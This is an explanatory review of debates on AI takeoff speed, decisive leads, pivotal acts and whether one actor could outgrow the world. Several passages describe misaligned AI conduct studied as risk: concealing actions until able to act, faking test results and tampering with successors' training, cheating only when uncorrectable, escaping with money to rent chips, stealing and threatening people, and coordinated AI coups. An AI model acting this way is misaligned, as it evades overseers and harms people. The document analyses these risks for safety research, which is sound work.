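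Researchers working in parallel also duplicate each other's work. Forethought leaves this duplication out of its simplest projections and says that including it would bring both the fast and slow cases closer to steady exponential growth.

These limits affect which project leads as well as how fast the leader moves. If experiments are the scarce resource, a small project with a brilliant idea may gain little advantage over a slower rival with ten times as many chips.

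### Yudkowsky's case for sharp gains

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) makes his case for an intelligence explosion by asking what return an AI gets from using its intelligence to become more intelligent. To illustrate a threshold, he describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron produced 1.0006 new ones on average, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced 1.0006 new ones each, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

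The outcome depends on how soon the returns can be reinvested, as well as on whether they exceed one. Yudkowsky therefore expects an AI to start by rewriting its code instead of building chip factories. He compares an investment that grows a hundredfold in a year with one that grows by a factor of 1.001 in an hour. If reinvested every hour, the second grows more than six thousandfold in a year.

Yudkowsky's main evidence that the returns are high is human evolution. If intelligence became much harder to improve as it increased, each step from our ape-like ancestors to modern humans should have taken far longer than the one before. But in the fossil record, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the one from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Natural selection made these improvements through random mutation, whereas an AI that redesigned itself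 would have foresight, and each improvement would make it better at making more. He also thinks there is plenty of room above the human level, because human brains are badly designed for much of what people now do with them, such as multiplying three-digit numbers, which most people can't do in their heads.

He therefore expects a "bottleneck or breakthrough". An AI too weak to improve itself much will stall without outside help, and a slightly stronger one will take off. Some systems in between may improve themselves slowly and steadily, but he expects that range to be narrow and any system within it to be moving towards the explosive end.

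Yudkowsky recognises that high returns alone don't produce a single leader. Knowledge also builds on itself in national economies, yet the most advanced country doesn't pull steadily away from the others, because its discoveries spread to them. China was growing faster than Australia at the time because it could easily import what others had already learned. Early humans did move steadily further ahead of chimpanzees, because the genes behind their improvements didn't spread to chimpanzees.

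An AI project would resemble the early humans if there were few leading projects, they kept their methods secret, and their systems differed so much that an improvement to one was useless to another. If, in addition, ability rose most steeply near the end of the process, Yudkowsky argues that a lead of only seven days could become a technological gulf, and the leading AI could shut down or restrict its competitors. He also describes the opposite extreme, in which many similar AIs trade improvements and none can take off alone. He leaned towards the single leader, mostly because he expected very high returns. If a trick produced superintelligence within five seconds, others would be unlikely to find it in the same five seconds, whatever the rest of the industry looked like.

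Some details of the 2013 scenario now look dated. In it, an AI works out how to predict protein structures after it has used up its quickest self-improvements, then uses this ability to build molecular machines. By 2021 Yudkowsky himself accepted that AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding protein structures. AlphaFold 2 only predicted structures and never improved itself. Predicting structures is easier than designing working machines, so this doesn't refute the scenario, but it shows that one of its milestones could arrive separately, years before any intelligence explosion.

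### Gradual improvement at AI research

In the 2021 exchange, Christiano objected that AI should get better at improving AI gradually, as it does at other tasks. People can measure how well a system makes further progress without human help. Before a system does this extremely well, there should be one that does it fairly well, and an even earlier one that does it badly. He couldn't see why a group of AIs working on their own would suddenly go from almost no progress to very rapid progress.

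He also explained the evolutionary evidence by arguing that evolution did not select for the ability to do science or run an economy, so these abilities could jump when brains changed for other reasons. Developers, by contrast, try to make AI useful, and technologies tend to improve steadily in the ways people are working to improve them.

Yudkowsky replied that a slightly weaker system may well precede the dangerous one, but that its effect could be much smaller. A reactor that could almost sustain itself did exist before Fermi's first success, about an hour earlier. A machine with 95 per cent of what it takes to copy itself doesn't have 95 per cent of the effect of one that can. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of its actions from its operators has reason to wait until it can hide them all, and may then act. He thought Christiano had only pointed out that evolution was different from engineering,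 without showing that engineering would produce a smoother curve.

Yudkowsky is right that a smooth increase in ability can have abrupt effects when a task is all or nothing, such as concealment. But AI research doesn't seem to be all or nothing. An AI that does half the work saves researchers time, and one that does 95 per cent lets them concentrate on the remaining 5 per cent.

Gradual improvement makes a decisive lead less likely because it speeds up the followers as well. A rival a few months behind would have systems almost as good at research as the leader's, so the leader would gain less from being the first to automate the last few tasks. But gradual improvement doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. Forethought assumes no sudden jumps in ability, and if *r* is above one, ordinary improvements are enough to produce accelerating progress. Christiano's objection therefore applies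 to a lead that appears suddenly, and much less to one that grows from a small lead people could already measure.

### Do large industries leave big gains untouched?

One project could also gain a sudden lead by discovering a method far better than its competitors' methods. Christiano thinks this becomes less likely as a technology becomes more valuable. When thousands of people are competing to improve something, somebody usually finds the best methods early, while they are still unreliable and bring only small gains. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane was a breakthrough, but others had to improve aeroplanes a great deal before they mattered, and by then aviation was becoming an industry.

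The two of them also argued about the game of go. According to Christiano, go programs had improved by about one "stone", a unit of playing strength, each year from 1980 to 2015. DeepMind's AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero then far exceeded this trend. Christiano first estimated that they were five or six years ahead of it, then raised his estimate to about ten after rechecking the ratings. He admitted that this was a big jump but attributed it to how little anyone had previously spent on computer go. DeepMind put far more engineering into the problem than any earlier team had.

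He considered nuclear weapons the most extreme plausible case. The Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35 per cent of the world's munitions spending. Even then, the United States would have needed several more years and tens of billions more dollars before the bombs greatly improved destructive power per dollar.

Yudkowsky doubted that investors and companies are as foresighted as this requires. Financial markets have many more participants than the AI industry and are much easier to join, yet they reacted late to Covid and to the troubles of the Chinese property company Evergrande. He also argued that law and custom can keep a nearly finished technology from having much economic effect. If cities won't change their roads to suit a car that can drive itself in 99 per cent of situations, nobody earns much from the car until it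 can handle the rest.

Christiano's argument is stronger for known methods. AI companies spend far more on research than they did in 2021, which, on his account, should make neglected gains rarer. But competition does less to prevent surprises from an approach that few people take seriously.

### Byrnes's *Foom and Doom*

In *Foom and Doom* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, expects a surprise of that kind. "Foom" is slang for a sudden, explosive rise in an AI's ability. Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI from today's language models, one that learns continuously from its own experience, as the brain does, and depends much less on imitating human writing.

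This AI would need very little computing power, perhaps one chip or less for each equivalent of a human mind. It would also develop quickly once researchers had the central idea. Byrnes guesses that no more than about 30 person-years of work would separate the first impressive version from superintelligence. Earlier versions would be less useful than the language models already on sale, so hardly anyone would use them, and superintelligence would arrive in a world not very different from today's.

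His version doesn't depend on Forethought's feedback loop, because even human researchers could make the final advances quickly. It also avoids much of the objection about experiments, since tests on such a system would need little computing power. Few outsiders would see it coming, because the usual warning signs, such as huge data centres and steadily improving products, would be missing.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, doubts that a new approach would arrive fully formed. He expects developers to have a weaker version first and to combine it with language models, because imitating people would still be a useful way to learn. The new method would then become part of the existing trend, perhaps making it steeper. He also expects the first powerful versions to run on very large clusters of chips. He thinks somebody with a large cluster will have automated much of AI research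 more than a year before anybody can train a superintelligence on a single gaming chip.

Greenblatt's objection fits the history of technology, where early versions are usually inefficient and expensive. Byrnes could still be right if the missing idea is so simple that a partial version does almost nothing. Nobody can check this before finding the idea, so it is hard to rule out his scenario or estimate its probability.

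Another critic asked what a superintelligence with so few chips could do in a world that still ran on human industry. Even if molecular machines are possible, developing them might take a year or more of real experiments, and until then the AI would depend on power stations and supply chains that people maintain. Byrnes answered that within days or weeks it could earn or steal a great deal of money, break into most of the world's computers, and hire, trick or threaten people into working for it. He thought that if civilisation collapsed, a few copies with solar panels and remote-controlled robots could slowly rebuild what they needed from scavenged parts. The critic replied that electricity grids would fail within days, along with most of the AI's computing power.

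Restraining rivals would be harder for an aligned AI than for a hostile one, because it would have to keep the power on and people alive, and couldn't accept the collapse of industry. Superintelligence that needs little compute would also be difficult to contain. If one chip is enough, the leader is ahead only because it knows something others don't, and a single leak could give anyone with a gaming computer the same ability.

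### What an aligned leader would find

Byrnes's scenario leaves no time for the defensive work that weaker AIs could do in a gradual takeoff. When the first aligned superintelligence arrived, computer systems would be about as insecure as they are now, governments would have no experience of anything like it, and rivals might soon discover the same method. The superintelligence would have to stop those rivals itself or quickly help people stop them.

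A software explosion is a less clear case, because it begins only after AI can do all the work of AI research. Such systems, and the slightly weaker ones before them, would have many other uses. If companies had been selling them for several years, the world might have changed a great deal before the explosion began. But most defensive work would remain undone if the leader kept its best systems for its own research, or went from partial to full automation within months.

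In either case, developers would have to align an AI that was changing quickly. With an *r* of 3, the fourth doubling after automation takes about a week. People could hardly test each new version thoroughly in that time, so they would have to rely on each version to check the next. Testing for longer would use up the leading project's head start.

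## Why might gradual progress make rival-stopping power unnecessary?

The objection from gradual takeoff assumes that when the first dangerous AI appears, the world will already have many systems nearly as capable. Christiano gave two reasons to expect this in his 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. The first is that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a better one, so somebody usually builds it first. The second is that a slightly worse AGI would affect the world almost as much as a better one.

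The power an AI gives its owner depends on what everyone else has. Christiano thought that even a crude early AGI, as far below later systems as chimpanzees are below people, would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage if it had appeared in 2018. But by the time developers can build one, their competitors will have AI that is only slightly worse, and companies, laboratories and armies will be using it, so the same abilities will bring a much smaller advantage.

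Christiano answers other arguments for a sudden jump much as he answers the argument from self-improvement. For example, if a jump comes from training a much larger model, someone will have trained a smaller one first.

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* applies the case for gradual progress to Yudkowsky's nanomachines. It argues that by the time an AI can design machines that overpower humanity, earlier AIs will either have killed people in more boring ways or have greatly advanced human research. It also argues that an AI probably couldn't hide its abilities until it was ready to attack, because developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, and this training selects against any AI that holds back.

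That is a good reason to expect people to know roughly what their systems can do, but not to expect them to know the systems' motives. Christiano accepts in the same essay that, above some level of ability, AIs with very different motives would all perform well in training, because doing so preserves their influence.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky replies mostly to the second reason, that a slightly worse system has almost as large an effect. He asks where to find a company that had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon did and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value. He also asks where to find a digital currency that came a year before Bitcoin, lacked only one of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. In both markets the leader takes most of the customers, so a small difference in quality can become a large difference in market share. But the examples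 give little evidence of how much online shopping as a whole changed people's lives while it was still a bit worse.

His point that law and custom can hold a technology back is stronger. For example, people can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that does it in an hour changes little while approval and manufacture take months. Rules like these could keep AI out of much of the economy but still leave AI companies free to use it in their own research. Weaker systems would then help to build stronger ones without doing much to prepare the world for them.

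### How long the middle period might last

On Christiano's view, people would have years at most to prepare. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, he guessed that one to five years would pass between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance that this would take only a month.

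Tom Davidson's model of takeoff gives a similar figure of about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson predicts significantly superhuman AI within another year. The post compares this progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

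Christiano based his estimate on the price of a given AI ability, which was halving roughly every year. That made little difference to the economy in 2021, since running twice as many neural networks wasn't worth much. Once AIs can replace workers, having twice as many of them is more like having twice as many workers.

He used the same figures to explain why AI wouldn't take off within days of matching human researchers. Suppose human researchers double AI's productivity every year. Once AI matches them at research, it is like a second team of the same size, which might cut the next doubling from a year to six months. Forethought's guess of a month or two applies to a later stage, when AI can do every research task and enormous numbers of copies are running.

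If developers train a successor every three to six months, as Beren estimated, a three-year takeoff would include six to twelve generations of models. People could find mistakes in each generation before they had to rely on the next, which they couldn't do in a one-month takeoff.

### Alignment research and demonstrations of risk

Christiano thinks aligned AI could reduce the danger during this period by advancing alignment research, convincingly demonstrating that unaligned AI is dangerous, and using up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might need for explosive growth.

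He expects AI to help with research in small ways, by generating ideas, finding problems with them and suggesting changes, well before it can double the pace of AI research. By the time it can do that, it should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research.

Suppose that, at today's pace, building an AI that could overpower humanity would take ten years of work, and aligning it would take twelve. If AI speeds up only the first kind of work tenfold, the dangerous system arrives after one year, with a twelfth of the alignment work done. If AI speeds up both kinds tenfold, ten-twelfths of the alignment work is done by then. The rest would take about ten more weeks, and a few companies might agree to a delay that short.

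One reader objected that having a half-capable AI first would only make the world-ending AI appear sooner. Christiano replied that AI doesn't have to be more useful for alignment than for other research, as long as it speeds up good developments at the same rate as dangerous ones. But equal acceleration leaves the order of events unchanged. In the example, alignment would have been two years late without AI and is still late with it. To finish alignment in time, developers would have to give it a larger share of the AI labour or slow down the other research. Christiano grants that AI help doesn't eliminate the problem, but he rejects the idea that self-improvement must quickly outpace alignment.

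It is also uncertain whether AI will be as good at alignment research as at making AI more capable. The 2026 point-by-point review of *AGI Ruin* is optimistic, because companies can train models on small tasks that help with alignment, such as catching other models when they cheat to get a high score and checking whether a model has described its own actions accurately. One commenter answered that models were far better at software engineering than at research that needs new concepts, because companies concentrate on work that is profitable and easy to check. Another pointed to published results in which AIs working on their own had done better at safety research than at making AI more capable. Safety experiments often need less computing power, so the AIs can make many more attempts. A sceptic replied that such experiments weren't typical of the work needed to align a superintelligence.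 The disagreement is about how much of alignment consists of problems with measurable answers.

For the rest, people would have to judge the AI's proposals themselves. Christiano is fairly confident that they could, because in almost every field checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it. This is less reassuring for a flaw that appears only once an AI is powerful enough to exploit it.

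Demonstrating the danger takes far less power than stopping rivals by force. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) said that if AIs do tend to seek control, researchers have a very good chance of producing fairly compelling examples in the laboratory. He was less hopeful about the response, predicting that people would keep using language models even if one threatened to murder a user's family over a bad rating.

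Covid had already made him more pessimistic about whether humanity would rise to the challenge of a new problem with very high stakes. In 2019 he had put the odds at even. Yudkowsky took a similar view, noting that rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed. Better evidence could still help people who already want to act, such as a regulator who needs grounds for delaying a release.

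### Using up the free energy

Christiano uses "free energy" to mean opportunities that a new AI could quickly turn into money, computing power or influence, such as jobs that people do slowly and expensively, computers with weak security, and mispriced shares. If aligned AIs are already doing the jobs, protecting the computers and trading the shares, a misaligned AI has much less to take. He would also have aligned AIs improve the equipment of armies and police forces. If computers can't be made secure, he suggests that aligned AIs might break into every vulnerable machine before a hostile AI does.

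Suppose a misaligned AI escapes from its developer with $10,000. It rents chips, does office work online, and once a month spends all its earnings on renting more chips. An hour of work costs it $1 in computing. If no other AI can do the work, customers will pay $50 an hour, which is what a skilled person charges, so every dollar it spends brings in $50. If thousands of equally capable AIs offer the same service, competition may have pushed the price down to $1.05.

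| Situation | Price of an hour's work | Cost to the misaligned AI | Its money after each month | Time to reach $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No comparable AI exists | $50 | $1 | 50 times as much | 3 months |
| Many equally good AIs | $1.05 | $1 | 1.05 times as much | 20 years |
| Many AIs, all slightly less efficient | $1.05 | $0.80 | 1.31 times as much | 3½ years |

The first row is exaggerated, since the AI would run short of customers and chips, and somebody would probably notice it. In the second row, the aligned AIs earn the same 5 per cent a month, so the misaligned AI gets richer but its share of the economy doesn't grow.

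The last row shows that the time depends heavily on the gap between systems. A 20 per cent advantage in running costs reduces it from twenty years to three and a half. Even so, developers releasing a new generation of models every three to six months would release seven to fourteen generations in that time. To stay ahead, the misaligned AI would have to keep improving at the same rate while hiding from everyone looking for it.

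Competition limits only what an AI can earn honestly. An AI that steals doesn't have to accept the market price, so its growth depends on how well banks, companies and data centres protect themselves, and therefore on the offence-defence balance. An AI that wanted only to destroy might not need to grow much. One of Christiano's readers liked the idea of making civilisation more secure but worried that a more sophisticated economy could also be more fragile, because companies arrange their supply chains for good returns in peacetime.

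Another reader noticed that the argument applies equally to a pivotal act, in which a project uses its aligned AI to stop every rival. That project also needs money, chips and influence, and slightly weaker AIs will already have taken most of the easy opportunities to get them. Gradual progress therefore makes it harder for one project to take control, whether or not its AI is aligned.

### What alignment still has to achieve

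People would still need to align very powerful systems. Christiano expects AI to become "wildly superhuman", with no strong technical barrier near the human level. In his optimistic scenarios, at some point AIs acting together could take over, and people are safe then only because the AIs don't try.

If progress is gradual, no developer has to use an AI that nobody has yet trusted with power for an unprecedented operation against the rest of the world. Each generation of AI does ordinary work, including helping to train and test the next. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that alignment has to succeed on the first "critical" try, meaning the first time an AI could do irreversible damage. Unlike Yudkowsky, he thinks people can learn something useful from experiments and failures before then.

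He compares the process to breeding people for friendliness and obedience. He thinks people bred this way would quite likely be friendly and obedient at every level of ability found among humans today. If the most intelligent of the friendly ones carefully managed the breeding at each stage, it might keep working far beyond today's human range. The comparison assumes that whoever runs the process can tell real friendliness from a good imitation.

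The 2026 review of *AGI Ruin* makes a similar case with actual models. Alignment techniques need to carry over from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and then to the model after that, but the ones used on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, don't need to work on GPT-5.4. When the review appeared that spring, companies were already using AI heavily in their own research, and the review found no sign yet of the sharp jump that Yudkowsky had predicted.

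Several commenters thought small steps gave less protection than this suggests. One described capability as starting at −50 and rising by one each month, with no danger until it passes zero and increasing danger after that. For about fifty months, every model seems harmless and every safety technique seems to work. The next model fakes its test results and tampers with its successors' training, although it is no bigger an improvement than the ones before.

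If danger behaves like this, fifty safe models are poor evidence about the fifty-first, unless researchers can measure how close models are to becoming dangerous. Another commenter thought researchers were getting worse at measuring this. Anthropic's tests for misalignment depended partly on its models being too weak to conceal it, and the company's reports on new models were offering less assurance than before. The reviewer's case is therefore strongest for faults that weaker models display clumsily and weakest for deliberate concealment.

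Aligned AI also has to remain competitive, meaning about as capable and as cheap as AI whose developers ignore alignment. Christiano wants aligned systems that run factories, write software and manage armies about as well as unaligned ones. He considers this a better aim for alignment research than developing an AI that can safely build nanotechnology. He suspects Yudkowsky objects mainly out of doubt that competitive alignment is possible.

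Suppose that people with aligned AIs control 99 per cent of the world's resources and a misaligned AI controls 1 per cent. The people could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the misaligned AI. If every group can copy whatever that AI does to gain influence, the groups together should keep about 99 per cent of the resources.

The result is different if alignment is a handicap. If the aligned side doubles its resources every year and the misaligned AI triples its own, the AI overtakes everyone else combined in the twelfth year. Starting with a large majority of the resources gives people time to remove the handicap, but it doesn't keep them safe if the handicap lasts.

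One defender of the pivotal act replied that aligned systems wouldn't be enough even if they were as powerful as the strongest unaligned ones, because attackers have the advantage. The disagreement is then about whether attack is easier than defence, rather than about how gradual takeoff will be.

### When many systems share the same flaw

In the cases discussed so far, the misaligned AI is an exception, surrounded by systems that would oppose it. Christiano's talk is about what happens if misalignment is common. He describes a world in which AIs run warehouses and data centres, write most code, conduct complicated lawsuits, make most financial trades and would fight any war. People understand less and less of what happens, so AIs also do most of the monitoring of other AIs. If one misbehaves, the others can stop it or alert people, unless all the most capable AIs have the same flaw.

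Suppose the world relies on 100 AI systems, each with a 5 per cent chance of being willing to join a takeover. If the chances are independent, five systems will be willing on average, and the chance that more than half of the 100 are willing is practically zero. If all 100 are copies of one model, there is a 5 per cent chance that every one of them is willing. The average is still five, but having many systems provides no protection when they are all copies.

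The second case is probably closer to the truth. Training an advanced model costs far more than running it, so most organisations will use a copy of somebody else's. Those that train their own have good reason to imitate methods that have already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. And if AIs help to build their successors, they may pass on their faults. Further training for particular jobs will make the systems differ somewhat, but it may not remove a flaw in the model they all started from.

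Copies of an AI don't necessarily cooperate, either. People resemble one another closely and still fail to coordinate, and two identical AIs working for different owners may have different goals. A shared flaw is most dangerous if it gives the AIs a goal they can all achieve together.

Ordinary success could hide such a flaw. Christiano told Filan to imagine an employee who cares only about getting a good performance review but can still do excellent work for years. If the manager reviews the work every week, the employee may fake a week's figures. When the manager finds out, he also starts checking whether anything looks wrong a month later. This stops the cheating, and each time a new kind appears, the manager stops it by checking results over a longer period. Eventually the employee looks trustworthy, but still cares only about the review.

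An AI trained in this way may learn not to cheat at all, or to cheat only when nobody can correct the score afterwards. Christiano doesn't know which is more likely. He warned in his talk that punishing small failures could teach AIs that any misbehaviour has to be "really, truly big". Yudkowsky also expects people to misread the signs. He thinks operators will mostly be pleased when a weak AI begins to avoid actions they would object to.

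Such AIs would behave well as long as a takeover was impossible. According to Christiano, each one's decision then depends on what it expects from the others, much as in a human coup. An AI that rebels while people seem to be in control can expect other AIs to crush it, but if it expects them to join in, it has no reason to hold back. A war could make rebellion more likely by making strange behaviour harder to notice and correct. So could a few early defections, if they made it look as though people were losing control and persuaded more AIs to join.

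The last step could therefore be very large even if capability never jumps. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that an AI catastrophe could well look like an abrupt coup that people would have little chance to resist. He considers takeover a serious risk in a gradual takeoff too, especially since the takeoff may last only years or even months. In 2021 he estimated that alignment failures would reduce humanity's potential by 10 to 20 per cent on average, allowing for the chance that they never happen. In his 2023 talk he put the probability of outcomes like these in the tens of per cent. He also told Filan that he knew of no long-term plan for building ever more capable aligned systems, only methods for the next few systems and the hope that experience would suggest others.

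If nearly everyone uses the same few AI models, the greatest danger is a flaw those models share. A small, careless developer who arrives late is less of a threat, because its AI will probably be weaker than those already in use. Stopping rivals would not remove this danger, because a leader who used a flawed model to do so would give that model the control it needed for a takeover. People would have to find the flaw while the models were still too weak to take over, and a gradual takeoff gives them more time to look.

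## Can one actor still gain a decisive lead if progress is gradual?

Gradual progress alone doesn't prevent one AI project from gaining a decisive lead. If technology improves very quickly, even without jumps, a project a few months ahead might have weapons and factories that nobody else can match. The critics of *AGI Ruin* expect competition to keep the leading projects close together, so that none can overpower the rest.

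Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one actor could still gain a decisive lead in a gradual, or "soft", takeoff. He accepted Christiano's comparison of takeoff to an industrial revolution 10 to 100 times as fast as the original, but put the chance that a single project or AI would become able to take over the world at 30 per cent or more. His main worry was a misaligned AI inside the leading project. He thought a project with an aligned AI might help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects instead of taking over. Such a project could stop rivals without a fast takeoff.

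### How long a lead would be enough?

Kokotajlo starts from military history and borrows the Elo rating from chess, in which a player 400 points ahead of an opponent wins about 90 per cent of the time. He thinks that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest country would have had at least that advantage over the entire world of 30 years earlier. For example, he imagines the Germany of 1939 attacking the world of 1910. He also says the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, when one of the new iron-hulled steamships could have beaten a whole fleet of the old type.

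Kokotajlo thinks a country 30 years ahead of all the others could have conquered them, though no country ever had such a lead. If progress were 10 times as fast, a 3-year lead would cover the same technological distance, and at 100 times as fast, a 0.3-year lead would. Leads of that length are common among technology companies.

One of his readers doubted the German example because the economy of 1910 could not have supplied enough fuel and steel to keep the tanks running. The same reader pointed out that the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001 ended in political defeat, even though most of the serious weapons in the country at the time dated from a war that had ended in 1989. A lead in years is therefore only a rough guide to power, since an army also depends on supplies and on what its government is trying to achieve.

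Another reader objected that the 30 years come from comparing great powers, which are already a large part of the world. A project spending a billion dollars a year is about 1/100,000 of the world economy and would have to double about 17 times to match the rest. Kokotajlo replied that Cortés started with an even smaller share of Mexico's wealth.

### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Kokotajlo uses a simple model to argue that a project could get years ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, though many people think it couldn't. In the model, projects discover ideas and choose whether to publish or hoard each one. Every project can use all the public ideas and its own hoard, but not the hoards of others. The project with the largest hoard is then ahead of every other, even if the others together discover far more, because it can also use everything they publish.

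In his scenario, the leading AI companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff. The first is a year ahead of the second, but spying, leaks and sales reduce its lead to six months midway through. He compares those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. But he assumes progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, which would make the figure 5 to 50 years. Six months would match a 30-year lead only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

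Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused two measures of a lead, the number of ideas the leader has and its rival lacks, and the calendar time the rival needs to reach the leader's present position. He compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car is always three seconds behind.

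Suppose that a project gains 100 useful ideas a year at today's pace, and the leader is one year ahead. A 30-year lead at that pace would be 3,000 ideas. When progress speeds up, a project needs less time to find 3,000 ideas.

If both projects make all their own discoveries and publish nothing, they follow the same path a year apart. The leader stays one year ahead, but the lead it needs to be decisive shrinks as progress speeds up. Once progress is more than 30 times as fast, a one-year lead is enough.

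Now suppose that 90 per cent of each project's new ideas come from public research. In Kokotajlo's comparison, most of the acceleration now comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The leader knows slightly more than its rival, so its own research goes slightly faster and its lead in ideas grows a little. But the rival needs far less time than before to reach the leader's current level. The table shows both cases, assuming that research speed is proportional to the number of ideas a project can use.

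| Pace of progress | Lead needed | Leader's lead if nothing is public | Leader's lead if 90% is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 30 years | 1 year (100 ideas) | 1 year (100 ideas) |
| 10 times today's | 3 years | 1 year (1,000 ideas) | About 7 weeks (130 ideas) |
| 100 times today's | 3½ months | 1 year (10,000 ideas) | About 6 days (160 ideas) |

In the last column, the leader starts with a thirtieth of the lead it needs and ends with about a nineteenth. Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century. He told a reader that this brought him close to the opposite of his original conclusion, because a decisive lead is harder to gain when research is more widely distributed.

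Kokotajlo still thinks one company could gain a decisive lead if it did about 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. The table doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the rival's own research is nearly as good as the leader's. Suppose one company does 30 per cent of the world's research and hides all of it, while everyone else publishes everything. At 10 times today's pace, the company gains 1,000 ideas a year and its rivals gain 700, so it needs ten years to get 3,000 ahead. At 100 times today's pace, it needs one year. Rivals would rediscover some of the hidden ideas, so the lead would grow more slowly than this. Kokotajlo's claim is therefore plausible for a very rapid takeoff, but much less plausible at the lower end of his range.

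Christiano told Kokotajlo that a major power might well pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He doubted that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagines a company taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and some trickery rather than fighting it, usually after the company's own AIs have taken over the company.

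### The cost of keeping secrets

A project that hoards its discoveries can't earn money by selling them. Kokotajlo did not think this mattered much over a few years, since DeepMind was then losing roughly a billion dollars a year and its parent company kept funding it.

Christiano objected that once AI is very valuable, projects that sell their technology can spend the income on chips and further research, and a project that refuses to sell falls behind them. If the world economy doubles every year, a secretive project with a fixed budget of $10 billion a year will have an eighth of its original share of world spending after three years. Kokotajlo came to accept much of this, and agreed that investors who could afford such a project one year might be relatively poor the next. But he pointed out that a government could avoid this problem by taxing the whole growing economy to fund a secret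 project.

A company might also sell access to its AI without revealing how it works, much as Google sells advertising beside its search results without publishing its ranking methods. This is probably the more realistic way to earn money while keeping its methods secret, though the secrecy is imperfect because rivals can train their own models on the answers they buy.

Followers could also form a coalition and keep their discoveries from the leader. Kokotajlo thinks this would be difficult, since any one member of a large coalition could leak or sell its secrets to the leader, which has far fewer people of its own to watch. If a coalition did succeed, he says, it would amount to another project that might gain a decisive advantage. Christiano expected such a coalition to look much like the ordinary world economy, in which case it would include almost everyone outside the leading project.

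### Do small differences in growth become large ones?

A reader who disagreed with Christiano about pivotal acts argued that even small differences in how fast AI systems accumulate power would soon become gigantic, because the systems would compound their abilities faster than discoveries could spread to others. If so, people would need a way to keep any one system from getting far ahead of the rest, and the reader thought every adequate proposal looked much like a pivotal act.

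How soon a difference in growth rates matters depends on its size. If the leader doubles its capability every ten weeks and everyone else takes eleven, the leader has to double about 37 times to get ten times ahead. That takes seven years, during which its capability grows about 100-billion-fold. If the leader's growth rate is 50 per cent higher than the others', it needs only ten doublings, which take less than two years. The argument therefore works if a moderate difference lasts through a long period of growth, or if the difference is large and the period is short.

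It is also hard to grow faster than everyone else for long. Another reader replied that growth is much easier with trade, which usually benefits the trading partner too. Tesla increased its revenue by about 50 per cent a year for ten years, but it began with a tiny share of the world's car sales and would have to slow as that share grew. The fast-growing East Asian economies also slowed once they had nearly caught up with richer countries.

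These examples come from economies in which being larger doesn't by itself make growth faster. If it did, a leader's size alone would keep it growing faster than the others.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines this possibility. A richer economy can't quickly produce more human workers, but once AI and robots can do all mental and physical work, it can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output. Davidson thinks the growth rate would then keep rising, although he notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

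His illustrative formula makes each economy's growth rate proportional to its size:

output after *t* years = *Y* ÷ (1 − *k* × *Y* × *t*)

Here *Y* is output at the start and *k* is the same for every country. Suppose *k* is 0.001 and two countries that don't trade or learn from each other start with outputs of 60 and 40. The first initially grows by 6 per cent a year and the second by 4 per cent.

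| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16½ | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The larger country needs only a larger economy at the start and enough time without limits on growth, not better technology or a military victory. According to the formula, its output becomes infinite soon after the last row, so the formula can only describe the period before physical limits take effect.

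Trade makes this harder, because countries that trade freely grow like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if it cut itself off, the other countries could form a bloc and outgrow it. An actor therefore has to start with more than half of the world's output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the country that leads in AI might reach that level. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a comparable rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

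No country can make everything it needs, so leaving the world's trading system would be expensive. Advanced chips, for example, take machines and skills from many countries to make. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might temporarily cut output everywhere to a third. He still thinks a leader might accept this, because an economy that doubles every few months or weeks would soon recover. The leader could also withdraw gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

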